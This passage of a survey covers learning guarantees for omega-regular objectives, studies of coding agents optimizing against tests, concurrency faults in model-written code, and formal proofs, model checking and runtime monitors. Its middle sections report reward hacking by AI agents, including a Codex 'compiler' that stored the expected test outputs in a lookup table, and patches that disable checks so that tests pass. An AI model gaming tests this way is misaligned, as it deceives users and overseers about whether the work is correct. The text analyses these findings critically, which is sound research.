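The reward rule needs memory. For example, suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a rule can reward only the current move, and a single reward doesn't affect the average over an endless run, so a car that visits once gets the same average as one that never visits. A rule that counts visits can give a reward of 1 per step for as long as the count is exactly one. In the general translation, the rule also records which transitions have occurred, and it rewards the agent for staying in a loop that so far appears to satisfy the objective. The rule can be exponentially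 large.

An exact translation doesn't restore the PAC guarantee, because average rewards aren't PAC-learnable either. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* instead gives an algorithm for average rewards that learns in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. At stage k it uses γ = 1 − 1/k and an allowed failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities add up to less than 1.65, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy it produces is optimal, but nobody can tell in advance which stage that will be.

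*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result without translating the objective into reward. The algorithm guesses that the smallest nonzero transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and tightens the tolerance and the allowed failure probability in the same way. If the true minimum is 0.001, the guess is low enough from the tenth stage on. The policies become exactly optimal once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. This happened quickly on standard benchmarks, but a user who doesn't know the minimum or the gap can't tell when it has happened.

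### Guarantees that need more knowledge

A PAC guarantee becomes possible again if the learner knows something more about the environment. In the two-environment example, knowing that p is at least 0.001 would be enough, since the learner could then calculate how long to keep trying. Several algorithms rely on such a lower bound on the transition probabilities, and others require the learner to know which transitions are possible.

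*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes instead that the learner knows the *ε-recurrence time*, T. A run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is long enough that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps has visited every state in such a group twice. Those T steps then reliably indicate how the run will behave for ever. The number of samples needed is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

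If the learner knows only the smallest transition probability, p_min, Perez and colleagues give an upper limit on T for a fixed policy in an environment with |S| states:

T ≤ 2|S| × log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|).

With ten states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 600 billion steps. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but a learner who has only the formula can't rely on that.

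Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, asked how much of this sampling is avoidable for objectives of the form "visit these states infinitely often". Their learner can sample any action in any state. It is given a lower limit p on certain transition probabilities and an upper limit B on the average time before a run settles into the states it keeps revisiting. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about 1/p + B/ε² samples for each state-action pair. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on 1/p. For "eventually reach the goal", B alone is enough. In the two-environment example, B is 1/p, so someone who knows B already knows how rare the important event is.

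A user who can't supply any such limit may still accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues point to a 2019 algorithm that runs within a fixed time and returns a policy and the best tolerance it can guarantee. That tolerance may be 1, which even the worst policy would meet.

The limit on p plays the same role as the limit on the number of states in Chow's testing method, and both must come from something other than the samples. A simulator's designer can read p from its code, but a delivery robot's owner has to estimate how often a wheel will jam, and the rarest faults may never have occurred in the runs used for the estimate.

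## What do coding agents produce when tests are the target?

Early measurements of what tools produce when they optimize for passing tests came from automated program repair, in which a tool edits a faulty program until it passes its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that one such tool, GenProg, had correctly repaired only 2 of 105 defects. It also found that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests only deleted functionality.

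Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the same question for language models. Some give an agent visible tests to work towards, then judge the result with other tests. Others re-examine patches that have already passed a benchmark.

### Separate features and combined features

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, belongs to the first group. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a whole program. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

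The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, 59 per task on average. Each visible test checks one feature. For an SQL database, which answers queries about tables of data, separate tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine the same features. One might join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in a single query.

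The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, so the held-out tests are meant to add no new requirements. A reference program passes both sets, which shows that a single program can satisfy all the tests. Zhao and colleagues then define the "reward hacking gap" as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

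The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. On tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code, the worst gap was 21 points, while on tasks with more than 25,000 lines it reached 100. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the abstract, they report 28 points without mentioning that the figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. The trend has an R²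 of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The direction is plausible, but the trend would be a poor guide to the gap on any particular project.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had gaps above zero. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which is a rough measure of programming ability. All the models had similar visible scores, so a user could not have told from the visible tests alone which model wrote the better programs.

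### Search methods and longer searches

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways for an outer program to choose which version of the code the agent should work on next. *Linear* repeatedly improves one version and returns the final version. *Autoresearch* also follows one line of versions but keeps whichever has the best visible score. *AIDE* grows a tree of versions and usually continues from the one with the best visible score.

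No method was reliably better. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest held-out score and Autoresearch the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. SpecBench's four authors all work at the company Weco AI, and three of them also wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, so they had an interest in this comparison, though the published results don't particularly favor AIDE.

Longer searches didn't close the gap either, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier version of the work, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix, found a similar pattern on 43 tasks in speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agent could see how fast the kernel ran by itself, but not how fast a whole model trained with it, which was the hidden measure. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10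 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

Some of that difference may arise without any cheating. If a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only half a percent, which may be too little to measure. Zhao and colleagues would still count the faster kernel as reward hacking if the whole model trained no faster.

They also tried asking the agent to review its own history for signs of gaming. When the review had a 15% chance of happening after each step, the rate of reward hacking on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. With a 10% or 20% chance, it didn't fall. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value would help, and each setting had only three trials per task, so the improvement may be due to chance. On a second set of tasks, one version of the review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

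### A compiler that stored the answers

The most extreme program in SpecBench came from Codex, which was supposed to write a C compiler. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each source file in the table and produced a program that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

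Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded it in favor of the lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting by visible score can have this effect when a faulty program is easier to find than a correct one.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
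|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. The SQL database had a more common kind of failure, and nothing in its code suggests an attempt to deceive anyone. The agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and each part passed its own test. But the grouping code could not find columns that the join had added, so queries failed when they needed both.

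Both programs pass the unmodified visible tests but violate the specification. Several other benchmarks study agents that interfere with the tests. Such interference is a separate problem because the test results then no longer depend on the program.

Separately from the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's tests on Claude's C Compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision. The goal was to pass a suite of more than 900 C programs that developers commonly use to check compilers, and the compiler passes all of them. However, it failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests. Nearly all of these failures involved invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. A C compiler should reject such a program, but Claude's C Compiler accepted it.

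The suite that guided the compiler's development contains only valid programs, so testing with it could not have revealed this fault. SpecBench presents the result as reward hacking under human supervision, but it could as easily be an oversight of the kind human programmers also make when nobody tests inputs that should be rejected. The held-out score may also be too high, because 150 of the 299 tests come from the suite the compiler was built to pass.

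### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues treat a positive gap as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. But the held-out tests are harder, because a program has to get several features right at once. An agent that honestly tries to build a database and isn't good enough will also do better on the visible tests, which check single features. Stronger models have smaller gaps, and this explanation accounts for that at least as well as gaming does.

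An experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of incentive. They expanded the visible set with tests that combine features and left the held-out tests unchanged. If the agent had the ability but lacked a reason to use it, the gap between results on the two sets should shrink. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They concluded that some of the combinations were difficult for the agents.

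The SQL result is less solid than it looks because that task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth 9 points, so the whole improvement amounts to about three tests. The experiment as a whole still suggests that the gap reflects both missing incentive and missing ability, in proportions that vary by task. "Reward hacking gap" is therefore too strong a name for it. The reason for the failures matters less to someone deciding only whether to deploy the database, because the combined queries fail either way.

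Some of the paper's counts also don't match. For example, it gives a total of 2,046 runs, but the figures for the three agents add up to 1,912.

### What a gap of zero leaves open

If the held-out tests are correct, a positive gap proves that the program violates its specification, because the program must have failed at least one of them. A gap of zero does not prove that the program meets its specification, because a program that fails every test in both sets also has no gap. Zhao and colleagues mention C compilers in their experiments that had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all. The gap therefore means little without the two scores used to calculate it.

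A program that passes every test in both sets could still have faults. The held-out tests are finite too, and Zhao and colleagues warn that they cannot certify full compliance. People chose these tests to cover combinations they had thought of, so a fault in some other combination would go unnoticed. Even if 93 held-out tests had been drawn at random from real use, passing them all would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

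Liveness failures are even harder to catch. SpecBench's tasks include a web server, a network protocol stack and an operating system kernel, which are all meant to run for as long as someone needs them, but every test of them ends. A kernel that runs for a week and then stops scheduling one process would get the same score as a kernel that never stops scheduling it, and its gap could be zero. The measured gaps are therefore almost no evidence of how often agents write programs that eventually get stuck.

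### Running more tests on patches that passed

The agent can see the tests it is working towards in SpecBench, but not in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of Python bug fixes. A wrong patch that passes the SWE-bench Verified tests is usually an ordinary mistake that they don't catch. But trainers use the same kind of tests as rewards, so it matters how many wrong patches pass.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three tools had produced and that had passed the benchmark. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the human programmer changed when fixing the bug. Wang and colleagues also ran all the other tests in each project and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. They left out failures that concerned only coding style, and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the human fix to exclude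 flaky ones.

Next, they asked a language model to write new tests on which the tool's patch and the human patch behave differently. The model found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily a fault, since there may be several acceptable ways to handle an unusual input. They therefore inspected a sample of 77 such patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't tell for the remaining 51.

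From this they estimated that at least 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would make the tools' published scores about 6 points too high. The estimate counts only the patches they were sure about, so the true share could be much higher. For many of the uncertain patches, more testing wouldn't show whether the patch is correct, because a tester first has to know what the program is supposed to do.

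Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy sometimes rejected a point with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" although none of its coordinates was imaginary. This happened only when automatic evaluation was switched off. The tool's patch disabled the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't include any such points. GenProg's patches had removed safeguards to pass tests in much the same way ten years earlier.

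### Tests written to catch wrong patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a larger sample and more aggressive tests. They took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents at the top of SWE-bench Verified's public ranking. Their method strengthens the tests in two stages:

1. It finds the lines of code that the human fix affects and asks a language model to write tests for those that the existing tests never run.
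2. It asks a language model to write patches that are wrong but still pass the tests, and then to write tests that reject them.

The second stage applies the argument that every finite set of tests has some faulty program that passes it. Some faulty programs will pass the new tests too, but they should be harder to write by accident.

The method produced stronger tests for about half of the 500 problems, and those tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. On a sample of 150 problems from the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the method strengthened the tests about as often, so harder problems don't necessarily come with better tests.

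Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which is right only if the new tests are fair. In one example, the web framework Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, and 25 patches that left out the conversion passed it. The new test uses other kinds of value, such as a number, and rejects those patches. This is arguably unfair, because the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

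They try to guard against unfair tests. Three language models vote on whether each altered patch is wrong, and if a test rejects a patch they consider equivalent to the human fix, another model loosens the test. But the models can all make the same mistake. OpenAI has pointed out that tests from real projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one specific change, and tests modelled on the human fix can be too strict for the same reason. The 19.8% may therefore include some correct patches.

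The estimates of 11% and 19.8% come from different agents and different methods, so the difference doesn't show a trend. Taken at face value, they mean that today's agents produce about four to eight correct patches for every wrong one that passes the tests. For the older repair systems SPR and Prophet, wrong patches that passed the tests far outnumbered correct ones.

### Asking the maintainers

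A software project's *maintainers* decide whether to accept each *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code, and they apply a broader standard than any test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or a model had written each change.

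Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted 68% of them, so METR counts a model as matching the human standard if the reviewers would accept 68% of its patches. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores. METR concludes that about half of the patches that pass the tests would not be accepted.

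METR's "half" is much higher than 11% or 19.8% because it measures the share of patches maintainers would reject, not the share of wrong programs. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but they could also reject one that behaved perfectly because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR says it doesn't claim the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that more recent ones might do better. There was weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but it disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

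### Programs that get stuck

Few published measurements address whether code written by language models keeps making progress, and those that do are indirect. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) sorts the failures of whole applications into categories, but it groups programs that hang or time out with programs that crash, so that category doesn't show how many programs got stuck.

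*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It gave 23 language models 115 problems that require several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side like the workers in the job queue. The models wrote Java programs in response to a single prompt. They didn't work as agents and had no tests to aim for, so the study shows which faults models tend to produce, but not how aiming for tests affects their code.

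Huang and colleagues checked the programs with Java PathFinder, a model checker that tries different orders of the threads' steps, up to a limit. These are the results for the four models that solved the most problems at the first attempt:

| Model | Problems solved | Deadlocks | Race conditions | Starvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 of 115 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 of 115 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
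| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 of 115 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 69 of 115 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

A race condition occurs when threads read and write the same variable without coordinating, as in the job queue without a lock. The counts for the 23 models add up to 47 deadlocks, but the paper gives a total of 68. The counts by model are probably more reliable, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat both with caution.

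A deadlock violates a safety property, but it can also keep a program from ever finishing. Huang and colleagues show a report on one such program, in which two threads wait indefinitely for new tasks, apparently because the program never signalled that there would be no more.

The zeros in the starvation column are limited evidence that no thread starved. Huang and colleagues suggest that the programs were simple enough for every thread to get a turn. But their check reports only threads that never run between their creation and the end of the program, so it would miss a worker that took one job and then waited forever while the others went on working. An endless loop that keeps the threads busy has no category of its own either.

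The problems also exclude long-run behaviour by design. To keep the model checker's work manageable, the prompts limit how many threads a program may create and how often it may repeat a step. In the one configuration the paper prints, the search stops after nine seconds or at a depth of 360 steps. Under these conditions, the checker could not detect the fault in a queue that fails after job 10,000.

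Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of the 829 programs that had passed every check and found that nine were still wrong. In two of the nine, threads did not terminate properly.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested whether language models can predict if a program terminates, using existing C programs rather than code written by agents. The models were often very good at this. When they predicted that a program would run forever, they also had to describe the endless run in a form that a checking tool could verify, and they frequently failed.

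## What can proofs, model checkers and monitors add?

A test shows what a program did in one run, until the tester stopped watching. A proof is also finite, but it can cover every execution because it deals with the kinds of step a program can take. In the job queue, a user can submit a job, and a worker can take one, finish it or put it back. Every execution is a sequence of these steps, however long it is and whatever order the workers act in. If a condition is true at the start and none of these four kinds of step can make it false, it is true in every state of every execution.

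A computer can check such an argument. In the *proof assistant* Lean, a person or a language model writes out the proof and the software checks each step. Dafny and Verus let programmers write conditions beside the code and leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver.

### An invariant for requirement S

Suppose each job in the queue has a "holder" field containing "nobody", a worker's number or "done". An idle worker takes a job in one atomic step, in which it checks that the field contains "nobody", writes its own number there and starts work.

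Requirement S, that no two workers ever hold the same job at once, is too weak to prove itself. S is true in a state where worker 1 is working on job A but A's field contains "nobody", yet worker 2 could take A in the next step. The queue never reaches that state, but a proof has to show this. It therefore uses a stronger condition, I: whenever a worker is working on a job, the job's field contains that worker's number. I implies S, because the field has room for only one number. The proof that I is an invariant goes as follows:

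1. At the start, no worker is working on anything, so I is true.
2. When a user submits a job, its field contains "nobody" and no worker is working on it.
3. A worker can take a job only if its field contains "nobody". By I, no other worker is working on that job. After the step, one worker is, and the field contains its number.
4. When a worker finishes a job or puts it back, I implies that no other worker was working on it. After the step nobody is, so I is true whatever the field contains.

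The argument doesn't depend on the number of workers, jobs or steps, so it covers the run with 101 jobs and the second minute as well as the first. If the queue had a hidden counter that caused a double take, it would have a fifth kind of step, and the proof would fail at that step.

The proof would also fail for the queue that reads the field in one step and writes to it in another. Worker 2 may write its number after worker 1 has started the job, which makes I false. The failed proof points to this step even if the two workers have never collided in a test. But a proof can also fail when the program is correct. For example, the attempt to prove S without I fails for a correct queue.

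### A ranking function for requirement L

An invariant can't prove requirement L, that every submitted job eventually finishes, because a frozen queue preserves all its invariants. The proof also needs a measure of the remaining work.

L is actually false of the queue as described so far, since a job could fail for ever. Suppose, then, that no job fails more than twice, that workers always take the oldest waiting job, and that a job put back keeps its place in the line. Give each unfinished job a number of points equal to the most steps it can still need:

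| | No failures yet | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| With a worker | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The rank of job 58 is the total for job 58 and all older unfinished jobs. Whenever a worker takes, finishes or puts back one of these jobs, the rank falls by at least one. Newer jobs don't affect it. If job 58 and 57 older jobs are all waiting for their first attempt, the rank is 58 × 6 = 348, so it can fall at most 348 times.

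We still have to show that the rank keeps falling, which requires a fairness assumption. Weak fairness is enough. It guarantees that a step that stays possible eventually happens. If a worker holds one of these jobs, the worker can end its attempt at any time, so eventually it does. If no worker holds one, the oldest waiting job must be one of them. Any worker busy with a newer job eventually becomes idle, and the next worker to take a job has to take the oldest. So the rank keeps falling until job 58 finishes, and since it can't fall forever, job 58 must finish. The same argument works for every other job.

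The proof depends on the rule about the oldest job. If workers could choose any waiting job, newer jobs could overtake job 58 for ever, even under weak fairness.

### Why the two classes need different proofs

*Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) showed that these two examples follow a general pattern. The paper represents a property as a *Büchi automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads an execution one program state at a time and accepts it if the machine is in an accepting state infinitely often. An automaton for "job 58 eventually finishes" starts in a non-accepting state, "open". When the job finishes, the automaton moves to an accepting state, "done", and stays there.

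An automaton can reject an execution in two ways. It may have no transition for the next program state, which corresponds to something bad happening, or it may remain among non-accepting states for ever, which corresponds to something good never happening. Once its dead ends are removed, an automaton for a safety property can reject only in the first way, and one for a liveness property only in the second.

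From this, Alpern and Schneider derived six conditions for a program to have a property. The conditions that rule out a missing transition require an invariance argument, and those that rule out staying forever in non-accepting states require a *variant function*, their term for a ranking function. A liveness proof also needs invariants to establish which program states can occur. In the proof about job 58, one invariant is that no job has failed more than twice. The 1987 result covers properties that have a deterministic automaton, one that never has a choice of transitions. Later work extended the method to the remaining properties.

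All six conditions concern initial states and single steps, so a finite proof can meet them. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) uses the same fact to build certificates. Each certificate consists of an automaton that recognizes violations of a formula and a ranking function that limits how many fair transitions can still occur from each state. If the function has a finite value in every reachable state, no fair run violates the formula.

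### Searching every state of a model

To write a proof, somebody has to find the invariant or the ranking function. If the program has finitely many states, a model checker can search them all instead. It starts from the initial states, follows every possible step, records each new state, and stops when no step leads to a state it hasn't recorded.

A model of the queue with one job and two workers has four states if taking the job is atomic: the job is waiting, with worker 1, with worker 2, or finished. The model has infinitely many executions, because workers can put the job back any number of times, but checking the four states is enough to show that no execution breaks S. To check L, the tool looks for a loop in which the job stays unfinished. It finds one in which worker 2 keeps taking the job and putting it back forever. The model therefore satisfies S, but it satisfies L only if the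 team assumes that failures eventually stop.

If workers read the field in one step and write to it in the next, the nine states within three steps of the start all satisfy S. The checker finds a double take at the fourth step, when both workers have read the field and then both have written to it.

The number of states grows rapidly with the number of jobs. With four workers, ten jobs can be in about 850,000 combinations of waiting, held and finished. Twenty jobs have about 12 billion, and a hundred have about 8 × 10³⁶. Teams therefore check small versions of their systems. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers use TLC, a model checker for Lamport's language TLA+, in this way, and that it can miss errors that appear only in larger configurations. Extending the result of a small check to a hundred jobs requires a test hypothesis, as it does with small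 tests.

*Bounded model checking* limits the length of the executions. The tool chooses a number k and gives a solver the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

If the solver finds states that make the formula true, they form an execution that breaks the requirement within k steps. If it finds none, the model has no such execution under any input or schedule. The check therefore covers the runs that a test leaves out, but like a test it stops after a finite number of steps, and a fault may appear at step k + 1.

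The result is a full proof of a safety property if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. In the four-state model, k = 2 is enough. For a real program, such a k is usually hard to calculate and may be enormous. For liveness, a bounded search can find a lasso that fits within k steps, but finding none doesn't show that the property holds.

### The gap between model and code

Bollig describes model checking as checking whether a formula is true on all infinite executions of a model. The result applies to the program only if the model matches it. If an engineer models taking a job as one atomic step, but the code does it with a read followed by a write, the checker correctly proves that the four-state model has S, and the real queue still sends two invoices. A model can also be too permissive. Bollig points out that it may include executions that are impossible in reality, so a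 reported violation may be misleading.

Strelbytska and colleagues name the lack of a checked link between model and code as one of the main weaknesses of TLA+. The two are written separately, in different languages, and nothing requires programmers who change the code to revise the model.

One response is *trace validation*, in which engineers record logs from the real system and check that each log corresponds to a path through the model. This catches many mismatches, but the logs are prefixes of the runs that happened to occur, so trace validation has the same limits as any other test.

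The other response is to prove that the code itself has the property. Microsoft's IronFleet project did this for an implementation of a replication protocol, including some liveness properties, and a later project, Anvil, proved liveness for programs that manage computer clusters. *Shipwright* (2025) extends such proofs to distributed systems in which some participants behave maliciously. It notes that much of the earlier work on liveness concerned protocols rather than their implementations.

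### Monitors that intervene

A monitor that sees each action before it takes effect can prevent a violation as well as report a verdict. In 2000, Fred Schneider asked which properties a monitor can enforce if all it can do is stop the program. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) recounts that this monitor has no information about the program's future and must either accept each action at once or abort. It enforces a property if every run it lets through satisfies the property and it leaves unchanged any run that already did.

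Schneider concluded that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. If worker 2 tries to take job 37 while worker 4 holds it, the monitor stops the queue just before the bad prefix is complete. But if a property isn't a safety property, some execution violates it without having a bad prefix, so after every step the run could still end up satisfying the property. The monitor must not stop a run that might satisfy the property, so it never stops this one and doesn't prevent the violation.

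Monitors that can suppress and insert actions can enforce more properties than monitors that can only stop the program. For example, suppose a shop handles one order at a time and must follow every charge with a receipt. This rule is a liveness property, and a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the charge back until the program produces the receipt and then release both, so the customer pays nothing if the receipt never comes.

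Jay Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor with unlimited power to delay actions can enforce all *renewal properties*. A renewal property is one that an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

But real monitors can't control every action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that simulates sending an email, which fails if the program is waiting for a reply, because only a real email gets one. A monitor also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have. Khoury and Hallé therefore divide actions into four types, according to whether the monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both, or only observe them.

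This is why no monitor can simply force requirement L. It can't hold back the user's submission until the work is done, because the user has already submitted the job. It also can't insert "job 58 finishes" unless it can send the invoice itself. It could write "finished" in the job's record, but the customer would still have no invoice. A more useful monitor would move job 58 from a hung worker back to the queue, though whether the job then finishes depends on the other workers.

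### How well AI systems write proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) says that writing a formal model of a real system takes an expert months to years. Language models could reduce that work, and their results on short programs have improved quickly.

*Vericoding* means generating code together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any tested model solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that reuses the data, reports rates of 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9% for the best single models. The best model solved 15.3% of tasks from *VERINA* (2025), a Lean benchmark that covers code, specifications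 and proofs.

The thesis attributes Lean's lower scores to the need to write out each proof step, whereas Dafny's solver fills in many steps automatically. *A benchmark for vericoding* gives a compatible explanation that places more emphasis on the models' training, which used Lean mostly for mathematics.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. On DafnyBench, where a model supplies the missing hints for a proof, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 725 of 782 tasks (92.7%) with a system that repeatedly repairs its proof using the verifier's error messages.

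Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module Lean projects. The best configuration completed 27, and ten were not completed by any configuration. The collection contains almost no concurrent or temporal protocols, because these were difficult to translate into Lean. These benchmarks therefore show little about whether AI systems can prove a requirement like L.

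### Separate results for safety and liveness

Strelbytska and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They translated TLA+ specifications into Verus and asked eleven models to prove one property of each. The 40 tasks, ten of each type, came in two translations, one by fixed rules and one by an AI agent. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded, and it could revise each attempt using the verifier's errors. The table shows totals for all eleven models.

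| Type of property | Solved, rule-based translation | Solved, AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 76 of 110 | 78 of 110 |
| Variables keep the right type | 73 of 110 | 75 of 110 |
| Other invariants | 75 of 110 | 75 of 110 |
| Liveness | 58 of 110 | 62 of 110 |

The first three types are safety properties. With the rule-based translation, the models solved about 68% of these tasks and 53% of the liveness tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra solved all ten general safety tasks but only four of the liveness tasks. The liveness and general safety tasks were almost equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

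The strongest models no longer show a gap, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40 tasks. However, Strelbytska and colleagues chose only tasks that they knew to be provable, so a perfect score doesn't show that the models can prove every true liveness property. They had also used Anthropic's Opus to find proofs, which may have favoured Opus 5. In a much larger run with the rule-based translation, their system proved 3,094 of 5,160 properties. The team can't reliably tell which of the rest are false and which are true but too hard for the system to prove. Most of the team worked at the firm Reasonable.

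Writing a model is a separate skill from proving something about it. Cheng and colleagues had AI systems write TLA+ models of eleven real systems, then used TLC to check whether the models had the properties that the real systems should have. The models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Missing or wrong fairness assumptions caused some of the liveness violations, though logical errors often stopped a model before fairness mattered. The AI systems were from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

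The best AI-written model of Etcd Raft, a program that keeps copies of data consistent, satisfied 92% of the required properties but correctly reproduced only 15% of the actions in the real system's logs. A high score on properties can therefore mislead, because TLC checked them on a model that mostly didn't match the real system's behavior.

People also prove liveness less often. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of proofs about protocols that let computers agree on a value, finds substantially fewer liveness proofs than safety proofs. It explains that liveness depends on timeouts, message delivery and fair scheduling as well as on the protocol. If network delays have no limit and a computer may fail, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement, so every liveness proof needs a further assumption.

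### Does rewarding proofs only move the problem?

A trainer can use a proof checker in place of tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trains small models this way, rewarding them when the verification software accepts their output. If the specification includes S, a queue that fails only with 101 jobs has no valid proof, so it can no longer earn the reward.

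When a valid proof earns the reward, the optimizer targets the specification as written. All programs with a valid proof earn the same reward, including those that exploit an omission in the specification. If the specification is S alone, the easiest queue to prove correct is one that never gives a worker any job. Adding L excludes that queue, but not one that marks every job as finished without doing it. There is evidence that this problem is common.

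In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the result must satisfy. Dafny still proved that these programs terminate, so they had the liveness half of total correctness but not the safety half. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification.

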